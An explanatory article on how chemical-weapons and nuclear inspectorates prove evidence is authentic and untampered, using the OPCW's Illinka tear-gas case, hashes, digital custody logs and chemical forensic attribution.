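# How treaty inspectorates prove their evidence is genuine in an age of AI-made fakes

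## What must an inspectorate show about its evidence?

In a 79-page report in November 2026, Ukrainian investigators blamed Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack. Russia's envoy replied that the report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, and that 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the report.

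An inspectorate is an international body that checks whether states keep a treaty or investigates alleged breaches. The OPCW does this for the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which 193 states have renounced chemical weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does it for nuclear material. The United Nations also sends fact-finding missions to investigate atrocities and alleged chemical or biological attacks. None of these bodies has a police force, and the state under suspicion often controls the site. Much of their evidence is therefore collected by others, such as soil that soldiers dug up, videos that strangers filmed, or documents that a government chose to hand over, and the accused state can call any of it forged.

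### Who may decide what

The IAEA has the narrowest task. States with safeguards agreements declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check that the declarations are correct and complete. The basic method in the IAEA's handbook, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), is bookkeeping. Inspectors count fuel assemblies or containers, measure them, and compare the results with the operator's records. Field instruments are accurate to within a few per cent. To detect the gradual removal of small amounts, inspectors send samples to a laboratory, where the error is typically below one per cent. Between visits, cameras and seals preserve what the Agency calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nobody has moved or altered the material since the last check.

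If a state's nuclear material accounts do not balance, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can act without proof of a diversion if it finds that the Agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons. A state with doubtful records is therefore in a worse position than a government accused of a gas attack, which can simply dispute the evidence against it.

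The OPCW sends out teams with different powers. On a technical assistance visit (TAV), a team goes to a state that has asked for help, takes over samples and documents, and has them assessed, but does not name a perpetrator. The Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) established whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria. The OPCW announced that the mission had found "no reasonable grounds" to conclude that anyone had used chemicals as a weapon at Al-Yarmouk in October 2017, a case the Syrian government itself had reported.

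Only the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) names those responsible. It can investigate only incidents in Syria where the FFM found use or likely use of chemical weapons and an earlier joint OPCW-UN inquiry had issued no report. Even the IIT cannot assign criminal guilt or rule that a state broke the Convention, as OPCW (2026) explained in the team's fifth report. It establishes facts, and the OPCW's member states, or prosecutors, decide what to do with them. In the tear-gas case, Ukraine's own investigators accused Russia, with help from the OPCW, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026).

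The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 member states, creates commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions by resolution. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights can also send missions on the office's own authority (International Peace Institute, 2017). Both kinds investigate violations of human rights law and, in wartime, of the law of armed conflict, but their findings are not binding. The Council often asks them to identify who was responsible.

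Under the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which has no permanent inspectors, the Secretary-General can send experts from a roster when a member state reports a chemical or biological attack. A team sent to Syria in 2013 reported "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets had carried the nerve agent sarin. It did not say who was responsible because its mandate covered only whether an attack had happened.

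### Four questions about one grenade

When a government calls evidence fake, it may be disputing any of four things, and the argument goes nowhere until someone says which.

1. Is the item *authentic*: is it the thing its supplier describes, from the stated source?
2. Does it have *integrity*: has it stayed unchanged since a given moment?
3. Have the investigators interpreted it correctly?
4. Does it support *attribution*, a finding about who is responsible?

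*Provenance* is where an item came from and what has happened to it since. The *chain of custody* is the unbroken record of who held it, when, where and in what condition. PILPG's *Chain of Custody*, a guide for human rights workers written by a group of international lawyers, also includes in the record why each person handled the item, for instance to analyse it or pass it on.

A case from 2024 shows how much a good record can prove. On 20 September Ukrainian border guards near the village of Illinka heard a drone, then something hitting the ground in their trench. One went to look and saw a silver canister like a grenade. He smelled something pungent, his eyes and mouth began to water, and he left. Two days later investigators from Ukraine's security service collected the canister, soil from a dark splatter beside it and, for comparison, soil from about ten metres along the trench. They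 filmed the collection, sealed the samples and wrote a custody record for each.

An OPCW team then came on a technical assistance visit. It checked the seals, packed each sample inside a second sealed package and shipped all three to the OPCW Laboratory, which divided them between two designated laboratories (national laboratories that the OPCW has tested and approved). Working separately, both found the tear gas CS in the canister and in the splatter. OPCW (2024) concluded that the chain of custody was unbroken.

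The canister's integrity is about as well established as field evidence allows, but only from 11:54 on 22 September, when the security service began its inspection. Before that it had lain in an open trench for about 43 hours, a period the custody forms don't cover, so the case there rests on testimony and phone records. The guards told investigators that they had orders not to go near the canister, and the OPCW team filmed the messages on their phones that had passed the news up the chain of command.

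The team also needed evidence from outside the custody record that the grenade had fallen into that trench on that day. It compared the soldiers' accounts with the photographs, the videos and their metadata, the stored data about when, where and on what device a file was made. It wrote that such metadata identify time, place and equipment "with certainty". That is too strong, since people can alter metadata. In the summary of a later report on Ukraine, OPCW (2025) used nearly the same sentence without "with certainty".

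The results were harder to interpret than the headline finding suggests. One of the two laboratories also found a very low level of CS in the soil from ten metres away, which the team reported without explaining. Either slight drift or contamination would account for it. The team also put chemical analysis ahead of a non-destructive examination of the grenade, so it could not describe the inner parts or the fuse. A sample may also reveal more than a chemical's identity. In OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), an expert group described methods that can help show how a substance was made and whether two samples are related, and it treated them as one element of a wider investigation.

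The custody record has no bearing on who dropped the grenade. The canister bore Cyrillic markings and the opposing troops were about eight kilometres away, but the team drew no conclusion from either fact. In March 2025 Russia attacked a later TAV report, citing "discrepancies" and doubts about the chain of custody. The OPCW's staff answered that their mandate was "never to look at where the grenades came from" (Rozei, 2025, *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*). Their task had been to determine whether the grenades were found along the front line.

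This is also why the two sides in November 2026 could argue without answering each other's points. If Ukraine handled its evidence well, nobody tampered with the Telegram post after investigators saved it. But careful storage doesn't show who wrote the post, which is a question of authenticity.

A chain of custody that starts late does not necessarily defeat a case. The IIT's fifth report concerned a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in Syria on 1 October 2016. The OPCW did not receive the key cylinder until 12 April 2017, after others had held it for more than six months. A munitions specialist matched the cylinder to photographs taken the morning after the attack, and the team then had to test separately whether someone had planted it. The team also received recordings said to be of the helicopter pilot talking to flight control. These would have borne directly on who carried out the attack,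 but the OPCW reported that the team could not verify them.

### How sure is sure enough

Most fact-finding bodies use the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". For the IIT this means "a sufficient and reliable body of information", and commissions of inquiry often ask what an ordinarily prudent person would have reason to believe based on such information. International Criminal Court judges need reasonable grounds to issue an arrest warrant and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict, so on paper an IIT finding carries about the certainty of a warrant. In practice the team gathered much more evidence than this standard requires. For Kafr Zeita, it reviewed over 15,600 files and 53 witness statements and consulted nine outside experts and specialists.

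The two standards differ because the processes have different purposes. Aksenova and Bergsmo point out that a criminal trial deals strictly with the responsibility of individuals, while a fact-finding mission pursues whatever aims its mandate sets. A trial can end in prison, and the accused can challenge each exhibit in court. A mission cannot jail anyone or compel anyone to produce evidence, so holding it to the criminal standard would let a government block a finding just by staying silent. Critics can fairly object that a public finding that a government gassed people does serious damage without any trial. The IIT partly answers this by keeping its records in a form that courts could later use and preserving them for a UN body that prepares criminal cases on Syria.

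The lower standard also limits the effect of a single forged item. The IIT bases its conclusions on the "combination, consistency, and corroboration" of all its evidence, so one bad photograph should not invalidate a finding. Courts rely on corroboration too. PILPG cites the UN tribunal for Rwanda, which accepted radio broadcasts calling for the capture of Tutsis as authentic after an expert testified that people had gone out looking for Tutsis afterwards, and two more witnesses described what happened before and after. Courts do not necessarily require a perfect chain of custody, though a strong one gives an exhibit more weight. However, ten videos that one group filmed and passed on are closer to one source than to ten, so investigators have to establish that their sources are separate before agreement among them counts for much.

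### Hashes and signatures

Investigators can record the integrity of a digital file far more exactly than a paper seal allows. A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file by a published method, and any change to the file changes the number. The widely used method SHA-256 gives a number beginning 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and one beginning 185f8db3 for "Hello", written with the digits and the letters a to f. The full number always has 64 characters, whether the file holds one word or an hour of video, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash.

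Suppose an inspector copies a witness's video on Monday and writes its hash on the custody form. On Friday a laboratory calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, the laboratory has exactly the file the inspector copied. But someone with access to both the file and the form could replace both.

An inspectorate can use a digital signature to show who signed a file and that the file hasn't changed since. The signer has a pair of linked keys, one secret and one public. Software combines the file's hash with the secret key to produce a code, and anyone with the public key can check that the code matches the file and the signer. Changing even one pixel makes the check fail. Without the secret key, nobody can make a code that passes.

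A valid signature proves only that someone who controlled the key signed this exact file. That person may have stolen the key. A device's clock may be wrong, so the time of signing needs its own proof. The signature also doesn't show whether anyone altered the file before signing it, or whether the recorded scene was staged.

The IAEA's handbook lists authentication, time stamping and non-repudiation (the signer cannot later deny having signed) as separate requirements. The IAEA needs all three because its unattended instruments send readings to Vienna over lines it does not control. The IAEA chooses those instruments, whereas evidence may also come from a soldier's phone, which usually does not sign what it records. Content Credentials, an industry standard for attaching signed provenance records to media files, is meant to close that gap.

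Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that somebody has made or altered with generative AI. They threaten authenticity much more than integrity. If an inspector receives an AI-made video, hashes it and locks it away, its integrity is intact from then on, but it is still a fake. Suspicion of staged evidence is older than the technology. For Kafr Zeita, the IIT considered a scenario in which people had planted an empty cylinder, pretended to be poisoned and filmed the result. That would have required a cylinder, a ward full of willing actors and years of silence from everyone involved. A forger using generative AI could make the footage without actors but would still have to account for the cylinder. The technology also makes it easier for a guilty government to dismiss real footage as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

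## How does a chemical sample stay traceable to the laboratory?

Chemists can show that a jar of soil contains tear gas, but not which trench the soil came from. An inspectorate has to rely on the people who dug it up and carried it to establish that. Most of the OPCW's procedure exists to check on those people and to limit the damage if one of them makes a mistake or lies.

### From the ground to the laboratory

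Before anyone picks up an object, investigators film and photograph it where it lies, note the time and write a description of the scene. If someone later claims that the laboratory tested a different object, the OPCW can compare the tested one with the pictures. Ukrainian investigators ran several cameras at once when they collected grenades in October 2024. One type of camera lost its date and time whenever somebody changed the battery, so its videos carried the wrong date. OPCW (2025) reported that its team checked those videos against footage from the other cameras.

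The samplers then take the object, some soil or vegetation from beside it, and a control, the same kind of material from a nearby spot that ought to be clean. If the control also contains tear gas, the gas may have drifted there, remained from an earlier attack, or come off the samplers' gloves. Any of these would make the positive result from beside the grenade weaker evidence. The control has to come from close enough that the soil has the same history, but far enough away that the release didn't reach it, and nobody can be sure of the right distance beforehand. In the Ukrainian cases it ranged from 5 to 20 metres.

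Each sample goes into its own package, with a seal that shows if anyone has opened it and a custody form that travels with it. In Ukraine the first seals belonged to the country's own security service, so intact seals are good evidence that no outsider interfered, but they can't show whether the service itself did. When an OPCW team takes over, it inspects those seals, leaves the packages closed and puts each one inside a second package with its own seal. From then on neither side in the dispute can get at the sample without breaking a seal it doesn't control. Keeping the inner package closed also reduces handling, which could contaminate the sample.

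Samples should reach the laboratory quickly because chemical warfare agents react with water and oxygen, and the intact agent may disappear within weeks or months. *Advice on chemical weapons sample stability and storage* (Timperley, Forman and colleagues, 2018) sets out the views of the OPCW's scientific advisers on how much a delay matters. A late sample still has value because the agent leaves recognisable breakdown products. The nerve agent sarin first loses its fluorine and becomes iPMPA, which slowly breaks down into methylphosphonic acid. The bond between phosphorus and carbon survives both steps, so these compounds still indicate a nerve agent of that type, though less specifically than sarin itself would. Very small traces can also stick to the walls of the container, so a second analysis may miss what an earlier one found.

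At the OPCW Laboratory in the Netherlands, staff unpack the samples in front of observers from the state that supplied them. They mix each soil sample until it is uniform and divide it into equal portions. Without the mixing, one laboratory might get the contaminated grains and the other clean soil. The Director-General then picks two designated laboratories in different countries, and neither knows the other's results. The OPCW accepts a chemical as present only if both laboratories report it, so a laboratory that made an error, or gave in to its own government, could not produce a finding alone.

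The OPCW tests laboratories for this network at least once a year by sending them samples with chemicals hidden in them. An A means that the laboratory found every chemical and reported them correctly, while a B means that it missed one or made a reporting error. To earn a place, a laboratory must have three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. If it reports a chemical that isn't there, it fails and loses its designation. In August 2017 there were 24 designated laboratories in 17 countries. The advisers wrote that the system's findings "will always be scientifically accurate", but a correction in 2025 showed that this was too confident.

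### The Illinka grenade, link by link

The silver canister that fell into a border guards' trench near Illinka on 20 September 2024 went through all of these steps. The OPCW (2024) published enough detail to distinguish what its staff saw from what they had to infer.

| Link | Who was there | What the OPCW relied on |
|---|---|---|
| The canister lands, 20 September, shortly before 16:38 | Five border guards | Interviews, messages on phones |
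| It lies in the trench for about 43 hours | Guards, under orders to keep away | Interviews |
| Investigators collect it and two soil samples, 22 September, 11:54 to 12:36 | Ukraine's security service | Videos, photographs, a scene report, custody forms, interviews |
| The samples wait for the OPCW | Ukrainian authorities | Ukrainian seals and custody forms |
| Handover and second packing | OPCW team | Its own observation |
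| Unpacking and splitting | OPCW Laboratory, with Ukrainian observers | Its own observation |
| Analysis | Two designated laboratories | Two separate sets of results |

The OPCW can vouch for everything from the handover onwards. It inferred what happened before that, and some of those inferences are stronger than others. The best evidence for the early hours is the messages on the witnesses' phones, whose dates and times OPCW staff compared with the official account. Ten minutes after the order to check the trench, a report of an object marked "RG-Vo" was being passed up the chain of command. Shortly after 17:00 it reached the border detachment's chemical defence chief in Zaporizhzhia. The security service heard of it at 08:32 the next morning and formed a team at 10:23.

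To stage the find, Ukraine would have had to start the messages almost two days before the collection, and the guards and investigators would all have had to give the same false account. A state at war could conceivably do that, and the OPCW's findings don't exclude it, but it would be much harder than switching a jar of soil. One witness to the sampling also told the OPCW that the investigators' faces had burned and itched while they packed the samples, but added that this might have been caused by sweat. A witness coached to support the case would probably not have mentioned sweat.

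The OPCW team documented the sample heavily from the handover onwards, taking 143 photographs of the handover and 149 of the splitting. The file names run without a gap from 0121 to 0412, and the pictures from the next visit to Ukraine begin at 0413. A missing picture would leave a gap in the numbering unless someone had renamed the files, so the unbroken sequence is only a small help. Laboratory staff extracted the contents of the canister with two solvents, since a single solvent may leave some compounds behind, and split the extracts as they had split the soil.

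The two laboratories agreed that the canister and the splatter contained the tear gas CS. Only one found a trace of it in the control, which came from the side of the trench, about 150 centimetres above the ground. The OPCW mentioned the trace in its results but left it out of its conclusions, as its two-laboratory rule requires. The trace doesn't affect the finding about the canister. It matters a little more for the soil, because the OPCW published no concentrations, so outsiders can't tell how much more CS the splatter held than the control.

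### Two more visits and a correction

Ukraine asked for help again, and the OPCW reported twice more in 2025. Its February report covered three drone drops in October 2024 and nine samples (four grenades, three soil samples and two vegetation samples). Custody was messier this time because the guards at Illinka, under heavy shelling and against their orders, moved three grenades from two attacks to a spot under a pine tree a few metres away. Investigators arrived on 19 October, a week after the first of the three landed, so their video of the collection showed only where the guards had put the grenades.

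To close that gap, the OPCW team used photographs that soldiers had taken on 12 and 14 October, and concluded that they showed the same grenades. It didn't publish how it made the comparison, but the grenades had many features it could have compared, including dents and scratches. Two had arrived taped together, one still carrying a strip of pixelated camouflage tape. The team was stricter about a photograph from the remaining site, near the village of Mariivka. The file name contained the date 2 October 2024, but the soldier had copied the picture to a storage device, and the team declined to confirm when he had taken it.

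Both laboratories found CS in all four grenades, and neither found anything relevant in the controls. One laboratory found nothing relevant in the soil from under the taped pair, while the other reported a breakdown product of CS and some explosives. In a correction published on 21 March 2025, OPCW (2025) stated that the latter laboratory had found CS itself.

The correction amended one sentence and replaced the whole table of results, but the table changed more than the amended sentence suggests. The new table omits two compounds related to CS from the same laboratory's results for all six of the other samples in which it had found anything. The OPCW gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the laboratory had misidentified the compounds or someone had made a mistake in the table. The main finding stands either way, because in both versions both laboratories found CS in every grenade. But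 the correction shows that the system's published results are not always accurate.

The custody gap was shortest in the case of 28 February 2025, again near Mariivka. A guard had intercepted the video from an approaching drone's camera and was watching it when his commander opened fire at about 30 metres. The screen showed grass and then went dark. Soldiers put out the fire and photographed the wreck within the hour, and security service investigators collected seven samples the next day, including the burned drone. According to OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025), its staff cut one grenade open lengthwise, which they had not done with the Illinka canister, and refitted the fuse parts found beside the grenade. They also noticed in the photographs what looked like a second fuse beside the other grenade. The Ukrainian investigators had not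 collected it. The OPCW judged that Ukrainian procedures were "overall" in line with international standards, a qualification it had not used in its two earlier reports.

The June report is also weaker than the earlier ones because the OPCW listed two findings among its conclusions without mentioning that each rested on a single laboratory. One laboratory found a very low level of CS in the control soil, 15 metres from the burned grenade, and one found a similar trace on the frame of the drone. Under the two-laboratory rule, neither should count as confirmed. The traces don't prove much anyway, because the drone had burned beside two tear-gas grenades and a CS grenade had landed at the same post five months earlier.

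### Objections and replies

Russia's foreign ministry accused the OPCW of violating the chain of custody and of publishing nothing about where, when and how its experts obtained the evidence, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. The complaint appears to concern the Illinka report. It is wrong about how Ukraine collected the samples, since the OPCW published the village, a map and the times to the minute. It is fair on a narrower point, because the OPCW didn't publish when or where it received the samples, or the names of the two laboratories. Without the date, readers can't tell how many weeks the samples spent in Ukrainian storage. Wartime security might explain why the OPCW left out the place, but it less easily explains the missing date.

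In November 2024, the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, answered critics by calling his experts the best international specialists and saying that they had his "total trust" and that each report explained its methods in detail (OPCW, 2024). That won't persuade anyone who already distrusts the experts, but a handover date would have given them something to check. The OPCW corrected its second report about two weeks after Russia attacked it at a March 2025 meeting, and didn't say whether the complaint had prompted the change. After the third report, Russian diplomats told TASS that the OPCW had found CS in "some alleged trophies" seized by Ukrainians, and that its reports had no real basis.

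By contrast, Russia (2024) told the United Nations that it sends samples from alleged Ukrainian chemical attacks for in-depth analysis to a defence ministry laboratory, which it described as certified by the OPCW. The laboratory may be competent, but a single laboratory belonging to one of the armies cannot provide the independent confirmation that two foreign ones do. Russian experts have also contributed to the OPCW's system. A scientist from a state chemical institute in Moscow, serving in a personal capacity, was among the advisers who in 2018 praised its results as able to withstand legal scrutiny.

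Custody procedures also do not determine which samples reach the OPCW. By March 2026 Ukraine (2026) had counted more than 12,500 incidents with hazardous chemical munitions. The OPCW's laboratories had tested 19 samples from five of them, and Ukraine had chosen all five. The results are good evidence that CS grenades lay at Ukrainian positions in those five incidents, but very little evidence about the others. A November 2026 report by Ukraine's own investigators addresses the separate question of who dropped the grenades.

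### Who takes the sample

If inspectors collect samples themselves, nobody has to take a government's word for where the samples came from. UN inspectors did this after rockets hit the Damascus suburbs known as Ghouta on 21 August 2013. They were already in the city, and they collected soil as well as blood and urine from survivors. Timperley and colleagues recounted that laboratories found sarin in the soil, along with both of its breakdown products and an impurity from its manufacture.

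But the inspectors reached the first site five days after the attack, a longer gap than the 43 hours at Illinka. They reported that other people had walked over the sites before them, and that some had arrived during the visit carrying suspected munitions. The case was strong because it rested on several kinds of evidence. Sarin binds to proteins in the blood, where laboratories can detect it long after exposure. Someone could carry a piece of metal to a site, but it would be very difficult to fake these blood results in dozens of patients whom the inspectors examined themselves.

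The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission never reached Khan Shaykhun, a Syrian town where an attack killed dozens of people on 4 April 2017, because it judged the journey too dangerous. Its members went to a neighbouring country instead, where they attended autopsies and witnessed the taking of samples from casualties. Local people and rescue groups supplied soil and other material from the town, but the mission could not verify the whole chain of custody. The Syrian government, which denied any part in the attack, then handed over its own samples, and these also contained sarin. On the narrow question of whether there was sarin in Khan Shaykhun, matching results from two sources with opposite interests may be better evidence than an unbroken chain of custody.

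It did not settle who was responsible. In October 2017 the joint OPCW-UN inquiry blamed Syrian forces, based partly on chemical profiles (patterns of impurities that can link a sample to a source). Some states rejected the conclusion, and the Security Council let the inquiry's mandate lapse the following month. Russia's main complaints included the lack of a site visit.

From the late 1970s, refugees from Laos and Cambodia described aircraft dropping a yellow substance, known as "yellow rain", that made people ill. In September 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins as weapons, at first on the basis of a single sample of leaf and stem from Cambodia. Refugees, guerrillas and journalists had carried samples out of the jungle, often long after the alleged attacks and with little record of who had held them. Other laboratories mostly failed to find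 the toxins, and UN experts could not get into the affected areas and reached no firm conclusion. Biologists then found that the yellow spots were full of pollen and argued that they were the droppings of wild honeybees, which also fall in places where nobody has reported an attack.

That explanation is now widely accepted, though Washington has never withdrawn the charge. Proper controls might have exposed the mistake, since finding yellow spots in forest with no reported attack would have shown early on that the spots did not prove an attack. A chain of custody alone would not have exposed it, because the leaves probably did come from the places the refugees named.

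Inspectors are back in Syria and collecting their own samples, with the cooperation of the new government. OPCW reported that they took 15 samples at three undeclared locations in November 2025 and January 2026. A sample taken at one of these in August 2025 had tested positive for a chemical warfare agent, so the team returned and took four more. A team that relies on samples brought by others can't do that. But going in person doesn't help if the evidence has been moved. In January 2026 inspectors visited a site near Aleppo where they hoped to see 75 undeclared cylinders. They took eight samples from large containers there, but the cylinders were gone, according to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

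### What AI can touch, and a European log

Generative AI can fake a custody form, a photograph of a grenade in a trench, an interview transcript or a file of laboratory readings, but it can't put CS into a jar of soil. Anyone who wants two designated laboratories to report a false positive still needs the chemical, and could have planted it just as easily before AI existed.

The risk lies in the links in the chain of custody that the OPCW inferred. For the three Illinka samples, Ukraine handed over 49 documents, many of them Ukrainian and English versions of the same text, along with video and photographs. Investigators judge such a collection largely by whether its parts agree with each other, and AI makes it easier to produce many false records that agree. AI can't so easily supply the people behind the records. The OPCW interviewed witnesses with only its own staff and an interpreter in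 the room, and it looked at messages on their phones as well as the official summary. These checks will matter more as documents become easier to fake.

Laboratory files are less exposed to forgery. A forged result would have to agree with one from another country, and the OPCW keeps the physical samples, so a third laboratory could repeat the test for a limited time. The OPCW's advisers recommended storing soil at minus 18 degrees under an inert gas, and would vouch for its stability for no more than six months. Their advice concerned warfare agents, and tear gas may keep for a longer or shorter time. If a government first disputes a result two years later, there may be less left to test.

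The custody forms could be better protected. In 2024 the European standards body CEN published *Digital Chain of Custody for CBRNE Evidence*, a two-part specification numbered CEN/TS 18053 (CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive). It replaces paper forms with an electronic log built around "custody transfer points", when an item passes from one holder to another. It assigns roles to mission command, reconnaissance, sampling, carrier and laboratory teams so that one of them is always responsible for the item.

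At each transfer the log records who gave the item up and who received it, the place and time, the package, and whether the handover went as planned. The people involved must authenticate themselves, and the system should leave them unable to deny later that they took part. The second part of *Digital Chain of Custody for CBRNE Evidence* also calls for an alert to the command team when something looks suspicious. The log shows the transfers as a branching tree and marks where the alert arose. A tree suits chemical samples because they are split into portions. The canister and two soil samples from Illinka had become at least eight portions by the time they left for the two laboratories.

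With such a log, Ukraine and the OPCW could have shown exactly when each package changed hands, which would have removed one of Russia's objections. The log would not have covered the 43 hours before investigators reached the trench. CEN left sampling technique, preservation and packaging out of the specification because it considered them covered by existing standards, so a careless or dishonest sampler could still have a perfect log. The electronic record also needs protection, since someone who gains control of an authorised account can make false entries that look legitimate.

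CEN warned that courts may reject evidence if nobody has preserved the record of each transfer, but its specification is guidance, and EU countries have their own rules on evidence. Neither Ukraine's nor Russia's national standards body is a member of CEN, and the OPCW does not have to adopt the specification. CEN approved it in May 2024 for a provisional three years, with a consultation after two years on whether to make it a full European standard.

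## What can a sample say about who is responsible?

If two designated laboratories both find sarin in a soil sample, that settles what the chemical was. Chemists have to use different methods to work out who made it, and their conclusions are much less certain.

To identify a chemical, a laboratory compares the unknown substance with a pure reference sample or with an entry in the OPCW's central database, which covers 10,720 chemicals. The answer is yes or no. In chemical forensics, chemists then look at everything else in the sample, such as leftover ingredients, by-products and contamination from a container, and judge how closely that pattern resembles the patterns in other samples. They may find that two samples are very alike and that unrelated samples are seldom that alike, but they can't tell from the samples alone which government was responsible.

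In its April 2026 report, the OPCW's working group on chemical forensics set out three questions for chemists: whether two samples have a common source, whether a product was made from a particular starting material, and which production method was used. The answers can help investigators establish responsibility, but only together with evidence about who held the chemical and who released it.

### Impurities and isotopes

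No manufactured chemical is completely pure. The OPCW gave the example of a crude sample of sulfur mustard, a blister agent. The instrument's chart shows one enormous peak for the mustard, and the impurities are barely visible until someone magnifies the bottom of the chart. Each impurity's peak is less than 1% of the main peak, and only some of the impurities are useful for comparison.

Some impurities appear whenever anyone uses a given production method. They help narrow down the method, but many makers may use the same one. Sulfur mustard alone has more than ten production methods, according to an OPCW booklet from March 2024. Other impurities result from accidents in a single production run, and if two samples share several of these, they may well come from the same batch.

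Laboratory studies suggest that such comparisons can work. Karin Höjer Holmgren, a chemist who worked with Sweden's defence research agency, and her colleagues built statistical models that could tell apart six ways of making one nerve agent and 11 ways of making sulfur mustard. Eight defence laboratories on four continents got closely comparable results when they profiled samples of a nerve-agent ingredient. In France, Carla Orlandi tested similar models on a pesticide as a stand-in for a warfare agent. The models correctly identified the production method for samples made independently a year later, and for soil and water that her team had spiked. But the spiked soil was fresh, whereas soil from an attack may have spent days in the sun and rain.

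Chemists can also compare isotopes, which are forms of the same element with slightly different masses. About 98.9% of carbon atoms are carbon-12 and 1.1% are carbon-13, but the exact ratio varies a little with the raw material. A finished chemical largely keeps the ratios of its ingredients, so chemists can sometimes connect it to a starting material even after purification has removed nearly all the impurities. The method doesn't work for phosphorus or fluorine, both of which sarin contains, because each has only one stable isotope. A more detailed version measures the ratio at individual positions in the molecule, but it needs a fairly concentrated sample, which inspectors may not have.

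The 2024 booklet suggested that chemists might eventually be able to infer the manufacturer, the region and even the season of production. Two years later, the OPCW's working group gave a more cautious and more reliable assessment. It knew of no method that could link a sample to a particular production facility without reference samples for comparison.

Warfare agents are also harder to trace than cocaine or heroin, because the agents and many of their impurities are highly reactive, so fewer impurities survive long enough to be useful. Blood can show convincingly that somebody was exposed to sarin, but in their first four reports on Syria the OPCW's investigators did not use blood or urine to trace where an agent came from, because the impurities are much harder to find in those samples. They had to rely on materials such as soil, clothing and metal, which a dishonest party could plant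 more easily.

### Syria's own stockpile

In Syria, the OPCW had material from the accused state's own weapons programme, which it lacks almost everywhere else. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and in 2014 a joint OPCW-UN mission took samples of a sarin ingredient while removing the stockpile.

Investigators used those samples after the Khan Shaykhun attack of April 2017. The joint OPCW-UN inquiry found three impurities in the sarin from the town that were also in the ingredient from the stockpile. The IIT later examined sarin attacks on Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017 and found a similar profile. One designated laboratory also made sarin from different samples of the ingredient, including two from the Syrian stockpile. The OPCW reported that the resulting chemicals "strongly correlated" with those from all three attacks.

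This is good evidence that the three attacks used sarin from a common source, and that the source was connected to the Syrian programme. Its strength depends partly on how many non-Syrian samples of the ingredient the laboratory had for comparison. The match is weaker evidence of who dropped the bombs. The declared stockpile left the country in 2014, so a match in 2017 means somebody had kept some of the ingredient back or made more of it the same way. In theory, an armed group could have obtained some.

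The OPCW's appendix on forensic statistics describes a similar problem with petrol. Suppose petrol from an arson scene matches the petrol at one filling station, and a security camera shows the suspect there. The station sold the same petrol to many other customers, so the match doesn't single out the suspect. In Syria, the IIT needed flight records, bomb fragments and witnesses to link the stockpile to the people who used it.

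One chemical test bore directly on whether somebody had staged the evidence. The IIT checked the insides of three metal fragments from Ltamenah and concluded that nobody had added sarin or its ingredients to the remains of ordinary bombs.

The laboratories could show less about who was responsible for a chlorine attack on the same town on 25 March 2017. They found more chloride in samples taken nearer the cylinders, which fits gas escaping from them. That helps to establish what happened, but it does not involve comparing the chlorine with anyone's stock.

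A comparison can also clear a suspected source. Sulfur mustard injured people in the Syrian town of Marea on 1 September 2015, and one hypothesis was that an armed group had seized it from the government's stockpile. The impurities showed that the mustard was made by a different method, in improvised conditions. The IIT judged it "extremely unlikely" that the mustard came from a state stockpile.

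I would put more weight on this mismatch than on most matches, because ageing doesn't turn mustard made by one method into mustard made by another. Smaller differences between samples need more caution, since weather alone can alter a profile. The comparison covered only the stock that the OPCW knew about, and questions remained about whether Syria had declared everything. Syria could have had an undeclared stock made by the other method, though the mustard's crude quality makes a state programme an unlikely source.

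### From a match to a probability

Forensic statisticians express how much a match should change an investigator's mind as a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of getting such a match if the two samples have a common source divided by the probability of getting it if they don't. Investigators first estimate the odds of a common source from the non-chemical evidence, such as witnesses and flight records, then multiply those odds by the ratio.

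In an example with invented numbers, investigators want to know whether sarin from a crater came from a particular state's stockpile. Before the laboratory reports, they put the odds at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The samples then match, and chemists estimate that a match is 50 times more likely if the samples share a source than if they don't. Multiplying the original odds by 50 gives 12.5 to 1, a probability of about 93%. If a match were only 5 times more likely, the odds would be 1.25 to 1, or about 56%.

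A ratio of 50 implies odds of 50 to 1 that the source is shared only when the starting odds were even. A sceptical government that started at 1 to 99 would put the chance at only about 34% after the same match. It would help if laboratories published the ratio separately, so that each side could apply it to its own starting odds. Investigators also have to avoid counting evidence twice, as they would if they set the starting odds at 1 to 4 partly because they had already heard about the match.

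If samples from one source always match, and samples from different sources match 2% of the time, the ratio is 100% divided by 2%, or 50. To estimate the 2%, chemists need samples from many unrelated sources, but the OPCW's group noted that datasets on warfare agents may contain only tens of samples. Suppose a laboratory checks 30 unrelated samples and finds no matches. If the true rate were 10%, it would get that result about 4% of the time, so it can only just rule out a rate that high. To rule out a rate above 2% with similar confidence, it would need about 150 samples without a match.

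A missing source can weaken the evidence even more. If another workshop has made sarin with the same profile and nobody has ever sampled it, the sarin in the crater could have come from there and still match the accused state's. The table continues the invented example, with starting odds of 1 to 4 throughout.

| If the accused state is not the source, chance that the unsampled workshop is | Chance of a match anyway | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the accused state's stockpile is the source |
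|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 50 | 93% |
| 1 in 10 | 11.8% | 8.5 | 68% |
| 1 in 4 | 26.5% | 3.8 | 49% |

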